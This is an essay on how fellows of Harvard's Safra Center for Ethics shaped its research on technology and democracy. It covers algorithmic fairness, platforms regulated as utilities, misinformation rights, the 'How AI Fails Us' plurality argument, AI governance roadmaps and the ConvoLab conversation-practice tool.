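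The court could equalize the false positive rates by giving up calibration. It might randomly rescore 240 low-scored people in group B as high. B's rate would rise to 36%, but a high score in that group would then mean a risk of only 43%, and the court might jail 240 more people without helping anyone in group A. Or it could lower A's rate to 8.6% by rescoring about 457 of that group's high-risk defendants as low, and around 320 of them would reoffend. The best option depends on how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. It also depends on where the base rates came from, since courts usually count arrests, and the police arrest more people in the places they patrol most.

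Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma. A group's false positive rate depends partly on how many of its members are borderline cases, so the rates can differ even when the court holds every individual to the same standard. If these philosophers are right, the court can keep calibration without equalizing false positive rates. But that conclusion rests on moral argument, which is roughly what Simons says statistics cannot replace. A calibrated tool can also predict the wrong thing, or serve a policy of jailing people who should be released. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the whole debate over fair algorithms is misdirected, because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

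### Political equality as the standard

Simons's own standard is political equality, the ability of all citizens to take part in public life as equals. Much of it comes from Danielle Allen, then the center's director. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel 2022) gives a short version of the argument. Eli Frankel was an Undergraduate Fellow at the center, so this is one of the few works on technology written jointly by fellows from two of its programs.

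They begin with the case that was hardest to classify on Wade's account of discrimination, a social network that chooses job advertisements by predicting clicks. Women click more often on advertisements for lower-paid jobs, so the system shows them more of those, and the pattern gets stronger. The company's engineers find that the best way to narrow the gap is to give the model each user's gender. Its lawyers say that American discrimination law forbids this.

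Simons and Frankel think the case exposes a conflict between two principles behind that law. Anti-classification is the principle that decisions should ignore traits such as race and gender, and anti-subordination is the principle that they should not keep one group under another's power. A sign banning Black customers from a shop violates both, so for a long time lawyers could avoid choosing between them. With the job advertisements, the company can satisfy one principle only by violating the other.

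Simons and Frankel use political equality to decide when anti-subordination should take priority. If worse jobs leave some women with less money, poorer health care and less time for politics, those women will have less say in how their city is run, and the company should design its system to reduce the gap. Simons and Frankel are less concerned about inequalities that leave people's standing as citizens intact, such as a baker refusing a gay couple a wedding cake, which they would still treat as ordinary discrimination. An institution's legal duties would depend on what it controls, so a mortgage lender, public or private, would have heavier duties than a website that recommends furniture.

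The argument is weakest where it links jobs to political power. Simons and Frankel ask the reader to suppose that the disadvantages accumulate until women vote less and take less part in public debate. A regulator would have to show something like this in a real city, and would find it very hard to trace the effect to one company's advertisements. The wedding cake example also supports their argument less than it seems to, since a couple who expect shops to turn them away may well feel less like equal citizens.

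They propose "positive equality duties", which would not require a regulator to prove the whole chain. Companies and agencies in certain fields would have to compare different designs before using one and take reasonable steps to reduce unequal results. Large companies would file equality impact assessments, much as builders file environmental ones, while a small start-up might only have to do an annual review and keep it. In the book these duties become an AI Equality Act. Existing regulators could enforce them, or Congress could create an AI Platform Agency.

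The proposal would also create a legal presumption that a company may use traits such as race and gender where strong evidence shows that doing so reduces inequality. This became harder to achieve for race in June 2023, the year the book came out, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Congress can amend its discrimination statutes but cannot overrule the Court's reading of the Constitution.

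### Facebook and Google as utilities

Simons wants more than equality duties for the largest platforms. In *Utilities for Democracy* (2020), he and Dipayan Ghosh argue that the government should regulate Facebook and Google as public utilities. Simons was a visiting researcher on Facebook's Responsible AI team at the time, and Ghosh had been an adviser at the company, according to CJR's *Can we make Facebook and Google into democratic utilities?*.

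Simons and Ghosh's precedent is *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court let Illinois regulate what grain warehouses charged because the business was "affected with a public interest". Under this older idea of a utility, a company qualifies if it controls something that common life depends on, even if it isn't a natural monopoly. They think Facebook and Google qualify because the companies' ranking systems shape which news people see and what people argue about. *From Private Bads to Public Goods* makes a similar argument that also covers Amazon.

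The companies would have to respect public values such as equal access, explain their systems to citizens and give regulators technical data. They would also have to keep advertising separate from decisions about public debate, as newspapers keep advertising separate from editing. The most unusual proposal would let the public help govern the platforms. Juries of citizens would work on the systems that remove or demote posts, and larger juries would consider questions such as how to treat political advertising. Citizens, officials and experts would also meet every month in organized discussions called "mini-publics".

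Juries of ordinary people would probably work well for setting broad rules for ranking algorithms, but much less well for the details, unless regulators could test whether engineers had followed the rules. Simons and Ghosh can argue that jurors don't need to know much about algorithms, because citizens care about what a system does, not how its code works. Someone with no technical training can form a view on whether a politician's threats should stay online. But Facebook combined hundreds of models to rank a single feed, and each contained small choices. If a jury said the feed should show less abuse, engineers would still decide what counted as abuse in thousands of borderline cases.

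Speed is a more serious problem. When Donald Trump wrote during the Minneapolis protests of 2020 that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", Twitter hid the post and Facebook left it up. Neither company could have waited for a monthly meeting. A jury could have decided in advance whether presidents must follow the same rules as everyone else, and another could have reviewed the decision afterwards. But advance decisions would cover only the kinds of case people had foreseen. The company would still make the first decision on anything new, and when a story moves fast, a later review may come too late to matter.

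Another risk is capture, the tendency of regulators to end up serving the industry they regulate. A specialist agency is especially exposed because it depends on the companies for information and often for staff. Simons wants citizens involved partly because he sees a danger in leaving everything to appointed regulators. Jurors chosen at random for a short time are hard to lobby and have no career in the industry to protect. However, Simons and Ghosh suggest that regulators and company executives could agree on the agenda for each mini-public. This looks like a mistake, because it would let the companies keep awkward subjects off the agenda. An independent body or the citizens themselves could set it instead. The equality assessments have a similar flaw, since each company would write its own.

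Critics on the left doubt that any of these institutions could control companies whose profits depend on resisting them. The Boston Review critic thinks Simons understates the fight needed to put democracy ahead of capitalism. Thomas Klikauer's *Review of Josh Simons' Book* mocks the liberal faith in regulation but still calls the utility proposal sensible. The objection is a good reason to expect a long political struggle, but it does not show that the institutions would fail once they existed. The critics do not offer a design of their own.

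### A right against misinformation

Matthew Macdonald was a Graduate Fellow in 2024-25. According to the Safra Center for Ethics, Macdonald's dissertation argues that the interests behind the right to free speech also support individual citizens' right against many serious forms of misinformation. Macdonald was a technology and human rights fellow at the Carr Center in 2023, so some of the work may predate the Safra fellowship.

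The center's summary gives the conclusion but few of the steps. One natural way to fill them in starts with the interest that listeners, as well as speakers, have in free speech. People need information to run their lives and choose a government. A censor who suppresses the date of an election damages that interest, and so does someone who sends voters a forged notice with the wrong date. If the interest is strong enough to give voters a right against the censor, it seems it should also give them a right against the forger.

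The forger is an easy case because the lie is deliberate, easy to check and impossible to undo after election day. A man who sincerely believes a false story about a vaccine and repeats it to his friends is a harder case. The story may do more harm than the notice, but he is telling them what he thinks, which free speech protects. Macdonald claims a right only against "many serious forms" of misinformation, so the right applies here only if this is one of them.

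The main reply is that enforcing such a right invites censorship. Somebody must decide what is false, and governments are tempted to call embarrassing reports false. Even honest officials make mistakes, and they are less likely to discover them if nobody may repeat the claims they ban.

Macdonald has a promising answer, because on this view the two rights "interlock". If both rest on the same interests, enforcement that leaves people worse informed is unjustified. That would rule out a ministry of truth but could allow lawsuits over forged election notices, or a duty on platforms to show corrections. Courts already decide what is true in cases of fraud and defamation. The answer works in principle but leaves open who should judge the harder cases. One of Simons's citizen juries would be more independent than a ministry, though its members might be quick to label an unpopular minority's claims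 as misinformation. The right is therefore easiest to defend for narrow facts that a court can check.

### Collins and Petrella on AI and democracy

Tantum Collins worked on machine learning and democratic government, though the center announced no particular thesis for the work. The subject raises a question about how governments should use AI in their own work. For example, an agency could use a language model to summarize 50,000 public comments on a proposed rule, which might give more citizens a hearing. But whoever tells the model which themes to look for would influence what officials learn, so Simons's argument about political choices would apply to the agency as well as to Facebook.

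Iván Petrella approached AI through liberation theology, a movement that judges institutions by what they do to the poor. According to the Safra Center for Ethics, during the fellowship he taught a graduate seminar at Harvard Divinity School on the movement's future to 19 students from the Divinity School, Harvard Law School, Harvard College and Boston University.

Liberation theology could plausibly give debates about AI a different starting point. Simons starts from the equal standing of all citizens, while a liberation theologian would start with the families whom Allegheny County investigates and ask what they need. They might want money for rent or child care more than a fairer score. But poor families disagree among themselves, and a theologian who speaks for them at Harvard has no more claim to represent them than an engineer does.

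## How fellows fed the center's research on technology and democracy

Fellows shaped the center's own research on technology to very different degrees. A few helped write its papers, others attended its workshops or joined its networks, and some only worked on a similar subject at the same time. This overlap is easy to mistake for influence, but the center has dozens of fellows a year, so the interests of at least one will nearly always match a new program.

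### Early interest in technology

Danielle Allen credited the community as a whole for the interest in technology that she noticed in 2017-18, and did not say which fellows were behind it. Of the fellows the Safra Center for Ethics described that year, Liz Fouksman came closest to the subject. She asked why unemployed welfare recipients in southern Africa still think that income should come from work, an attitude that could get in the way of a basic income if machines take over more jobs. But she was studying attitudes to work, and there is no sign that her project prompted Allen's plans for events on technology.

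The fellows' part in the center's research is easier to trace through its events in 2020-21. In February 2021 the center held a research workshop on digital public infrastructure, which usually means online systems that serve the public rather than a company's shareholders. Linda Eggert, who was writing on machines and moral decisions that year, took part. The center did not mention Glen Weyl, the Microsoft economist, in connection with the workshop, though he was a Visiting Fellow at the time and would have been an obvious guest. In March the philosopher Seth Lazar gave a public lecture on what is wrong with automated influence, and Eggert co-chaired a seminar with him. Lazar was a guest speaker, not a fellow, but he later joined the center's network on technology.

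Faculty also influenced the fellows. Mathias Risse, who co-directed the Graduate Fellows program, was Eggert's adviser, and she sat in on his course on the philosophy of technology.

The Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative (JHD) grew out of policy papers on COVID-19 that the center's scholars wrote in spring 2020. The technology research became part of the initiative later.

### The argument of "How AI Fails Us"

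Weyl's clearest contribution was to *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues 2021), which JHD and Harvard's Carr Center published in December 2021, after his fellowship had ended. He was one of seven authors. The title page lists him and the lead author, Divya Siddarth, under Microsoft and RadicalxChange, a foundation Weyl started. Allen, another author, was on leave from directing the center that year. The other four were the economist Daron Acemoglu, the AI scholar Kate Crawford, the sociologist James Evans and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. Weyl may have started work on the paper during his fellowship, but it was hardly a product of the fellowship program.

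The authors also thanked Tantum Collins, who held a JHD post two years later. The research program may have led to his fellowship, rather than the other way round.

The paper's argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The dominant vision of AI is of large autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields.
2. This vision misunderstands intelligence, which is social. People are clever largely because they learn from one another and work together.
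3. Pursuing it is unproductive. Developers optimize for copying humans on artificial measures when they could be improving the larger systems in which people and machines work.
4. Pursuing it is also dangerous, because power, money and decisions end up with an engineering elite.
5. Another tradition, of technology that helps people create and cooperate, has already produced successes such as the personal computer and the internet.
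6. Researchers and funders should therefore turn from centralized general AI to a plurality of approaches in that tradition.

Plurality here is the view that technology should support cooperation among diverse people and groups, not replace or centralize their judgment. Siddarth and colleagues point to Wikipedia and to Taiwan's digital democracy project. Taiwan has used a tool called Polis, in which people write short statements about a disputed policy, such as how to regulate Uber, and vote on one another's. The software then groups voters with similar opinions and picks out the statements that several groups support. Officials can start from those statements, but the software does not decide the policy.

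The journalist Roli Mahajan lists two more of the paper's examples, cryptocurrencies and eBird, a site where bird watchers report sightings for scientists to use. eBird is a good example of many people building something together, but cryptocurrencies are a poor one because a small number of holders own much of the supply and most buyers seem to be speculating.

### Which premises have survived

The third premise has held up worst. General-purpose AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it often finishes programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2021 a critic could still say that high test scores were weak evidence that AI could do useful work, but by late 2026 that was no longer believable.

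The authors could argue instead that the same money would have achieved more if developers had spent it on tools for cooperation. AI progress cannot refute this, because nobody can observe what would have happened if funders had taken that advice. But this premise is much weaker than the original, and it assumes that one can tell technology that complements people from technology that replaces them. That has become harder, because a single model can help a mathematician with a proof and also do a junior programmer's whole job. Whether it complements or replaces people depends a good deal on who is using it and what for.

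The second premise is stronger. Today's models learned from text that millions of people wrote, including Wikipedia, so their success is partly due to pooled human effort. Someone who thinks intelligence is a single general capacity will instead see that success as evidence that machines are moving up one scale and will pass us on it. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) connects this disagreement to regulation. People who believe in one general intelligence tend to want rules triggered by how capable a system is. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, mostly sorts risks by where a system is used, which suits those who think abilities depend on context.

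Progress in AI has strengthened the fourth premise, about power. A machine that can do the work of thousands of experts gives its owner far more power than one that doesn't work. This creates some tension within the paper, because the more it was wrong about productivity, the more likely it is to be right about power. Acemoglu's other research can ease the tension with the idea that some automation is just good enough to replace workers without raising output much. A supermarket's self-checkout, for example, moves income from cashiers to owners, but the shopping takes as long as before. That describes some uses of AI, though not the ones that have most impressed people since 2021.

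Models that anyone can download spread some of this power, but running them at scale takes computing equipment that few organizations own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, separates unemployment from power centralization, which it defines to include the advantage of those who own or have access to powerful systems. Separating them makes sense because a country could keep all its jobs and still let a few companies decide what everyone's AI will and won't do.

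Even if the premise about power is true, the conclusion may not follow. Many independent systems can race one another, collude or get stuck, and a regulator has to watch all of them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers the objection that one well-aligned system would be safer. It concedes that decentralization guarantees nothing by itself and relies on institutions such as reputation systems and coordination protocols. Wikipedia supports that reply. It works because volunteers wrote rules, revert vandalism and ban people, and without that work an encyclopedia that anyone can edit would be useless. Supporting plurality therefore means building such institutions, which is slower and less glamorous than redirecting research grants.

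### GETTING-Plurality and its move

In 2022-23 JHD launched a research network, GETTING-Plurality, to work on these questions. The name stands for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance through Plurality". Its members study how democracies should govern technology and how technology could help them govern better. They include philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists.

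Fellows helped write JHD's work on technology that year. The Safra Center reported white papers on subjects from blockchain to generative AI. One of them, "Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies", covered blockchain projects and the Fediverse, a set of independently run social networks that can exchange posts. Its authors included Allen, Siddarth, Weyl, Josh Simons and Eli Frankel. Weyl, Simons and Frankel had each held a different kind of fellowship at the center. This paper has the strongest link to the fellowships of any work from JHD's technology program.

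Weyl's influence also shows in the network's partners. The *GETTING-Plurality Research Network* page from MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, lists nine, including Microsoft Research and RadicalxChange. It is hard to know how much of the idea of plurality came from Weyl, because Allen had been writing for years about how democracies can use their diversity well, and the two probably arrived at the idea from different directions.

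The network is now based at Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, and Allen leads it. It most likely moved during the 2023-24 academic year. It was still part of JHD when Allen stepped down as the center's director in mid-2023, and over the following year her successor, Eric Beerbohm, closed JHD and moved its projects elsewhere. The Ash Center, the part of Harvard's Kennedy School that houses the Allen Lab, had a copy of "How AI Fails Us" on its website by April 2024. This is consistent with the move date but is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can host an old paper.

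In its final account of the program, the Safra Center for Ethics called JHD's technology papers influential. It named its partners, the Carr Center and the Omidyar Network, but did not name any law or company policy that the papers had changed.

### The "Roadmap for Governing AI"

Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, was a Visiting Fellow in 2022-23. The center's annual report lists her post but no project. In January 2024, about half a year after that academic year ended, she, Allen, Sarah Hubbard and others published "A Roadmap for Governing AI". Allen was by then a professor and former director, and Hubbard was on the Allen Lab's staff. Stanger's own biographies describe her as co-director of GETTING-Plurality with Allen, so she clearly took part in the program, but it is uncertain how much of the Roadmap she worked on while she was a fellow.

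The Roadmap mainly argues that governments think about AI too defensively. They list harms and try to prevent them, when they should also ask what they want the technology for. It answers that question with "power-sharing liberalism", Allen's theory that a just society protects people's political power as carefully as their private freedoms. It recommends large investments in public goods, personnel and democracy itself. A government that took this advice might pay for computing power that universities and towns could use, hire engineers who can question a company's claims, and give citizens a regular part in decisions about AI.

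*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly proposes public AI infrastructure, so that states and citizens have their own AI and do not depend entirely on companies. It also proposes independent oversight bodies that could subpoena evidence.

Critics could object that the Roadmap is too broad to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company tested a model for its ability to help someone build a weapon, but can't easily check whether the model leaves citizens with more political power. Public investment also takes years, while companies release new models every few months. One of the Roadmap's recommendations can be defended well against these objections, because even the narrowest safety rule needs officials who understand what they are inspecting. Public AI systems are harder to defend, because if a government's model lags far behind the commercial ones, few people will use it and the companies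 will keep their power.

The lab and the center still cooperated to some extent after the network left. In April 2026 the center announced a study by Hubbard, Andrei Stupu and David Kidd, the center's chief assessment scientist, under the headline "Trusting AI with Ethical Questions? Not so Fast". The center did not credit any fellows in the announcement.

### Ethics in computer science courses

The fellowships were also connected to technology through teaching. Embedded EthiCS puts short ethics modules into Harvard's computer science courses. In a machine learning course, for instance, a philosopher might spend one class discussing whether it is ethical for a bank to use an applicant's address to predict whether she will repay a loan. The philosopher Alison Simmons helped lead the program in 2020-21.

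That year Cat Wade, the Ethics Pedagogy Fellow who was writing on algorithmic discrimination, evaluated the program in a 17-page report. She looked at whether the program could grow and whether other disciplines could adopt it. The center's announcement of the report did not include her conclusions.

The program grew after Wade evaluated it. Allen wrote in 2023 that universities all over the country had copied it, and that year the program helped to start a regional conference on technology ethics with MIT and Northeastern. In the second half of 2026 it moved to the Safra Center, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *News & Events*. It is unclear whether Wade's evaluation contributed to any of this. The program was already expanding beyond computer science in the year of her evaluation, and without her findings nobody can tell whether the program's leaders followed her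 advice.

### Research on technology under Beerbohm

Beerbohm turned the center toward civil discourse, but it kept working on AI. In June 2024 it held a forum on AI ethics for company directors, where Nien-hê Hsieh of Harvard Business School led a session. Hsieh had been a Graduate Fellow in 1997 and a Faculty Fellow ten years later, and co-directed JHD. His case suggests that a fellowship can matter to the center's research long after it ends, which a count of a single year's projects would miss. Staff researchers have done much of the later writing for the business program, including an article on American AI law for a Latvian legal journal in December 2025.

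Adriana Alfaro Altamirano came to the center to pursue her project on listening and to help build its work on discourse. A later news item from the center is about what the "art of listening" amounts to in social media, court trials, classrooms, citizens' assemblies and the street. No author is named in its summary, but it probably describes her project. If so, social media was only one of several settings, and the project was more about listening than about technology.

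### Practicing arguments with a machine

Hanna Sistek, a political scientist and former journalist, is a 2026-27 Civil Discourse Fellow. She is developing ConvoLab, a program for practicing difficult political conversations. According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Hanna Sistek*, it uses two AI agents. One plays the conversation partner, and the other is a coach that gives feedback and nudges based on research about how to talk across party lines.

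Suppose a woman dreads arguing about gun control with her uncle at Thanksgiving. She could rehearse with an agent that defends his views. If she calls one of his opinions idiotic, the coach might suggest that she first ask what he is worried about. She can then try again, which she could not do with the real uncle.

ConvoLab has no published results yet, but other groups have tested or built similar tools. Brigham Young University's *Artificial intelligence and improving democratic skills* describes using one AI agent to train people in political discussion and another to give them practice. The researchers also use the practice agent to evaluate what people have learned, which is convenient but risky, since someone may have learned only how to talk to an AI. *Squat Rack*, from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, describes a spoken version in which users argue with a hostile agent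 and then review the conversation with a coach. Its developers consider it an open question whether the skills carry over to conversations with people.

Two experiments give some reason for hope. In one, a language model suggested ways for people to make their partners feel understood while discussing a divisive topic. The suggestions improved the tone and reported quality of the conversations without systematically changing people's policy positions, according to The New Institute's *Artificial intelligence and the democratic discourse with Lisa Argyle*. But the model helped during the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better after the help stopped.

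In the other, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had people chat with one of three bots. One argued firmly against the person's view on a subject such as gun regulation. Another also argued against it, but was more accepting of different views and asked questions. The third discussed a non-political subject. People who faced counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who had the non-political chat. The more accepting bot also made people warmer toward opponents and more willing to talk to them. That is encouraging for ConvoLab, although people who are willing to have such a conversation may not be good at it.

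A convincing test of ConvoLab would randomly assign people to use it or not, then pair each of them some weeks later with a real person who disagrees with them. That person would rate the conversation without knowing whether their partner had practiced.

The second experiment also raises the question of whether to count it as a success if ConvoLab's users become more moderate, as some people will. An abolitionist in 1850 held an extreme view and was right, so a coach that softened it would have done harm. A tool for teaching conversation should probably aim to improve conversations without changing opinions, as in the Argyle experiment, and leave users to be persuaded by the arguments.

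At a center panel in spring 2026, speakers discussed whether AI guidance makes us better at hard conversations or makes others doubt that our words are our own. ConvoLab mostly avoids that doubt, because the woman in the example still has to find her own words at dinner. Another center event considered a harder case, a society in which AI tools increase political engagement but people meet face to face less often. ConvoLab will have failed if she enjoys talking to the patient artificial uncle so much that she stops visiting her real one.

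ConvoLab fits the idea of plurality fairly well, since it is meant to help people deal with one another and leaves the judgment to them. But the network that developed the idea had probably left the center two years before Sistek arrived, and there is no evidence that she drew on it.
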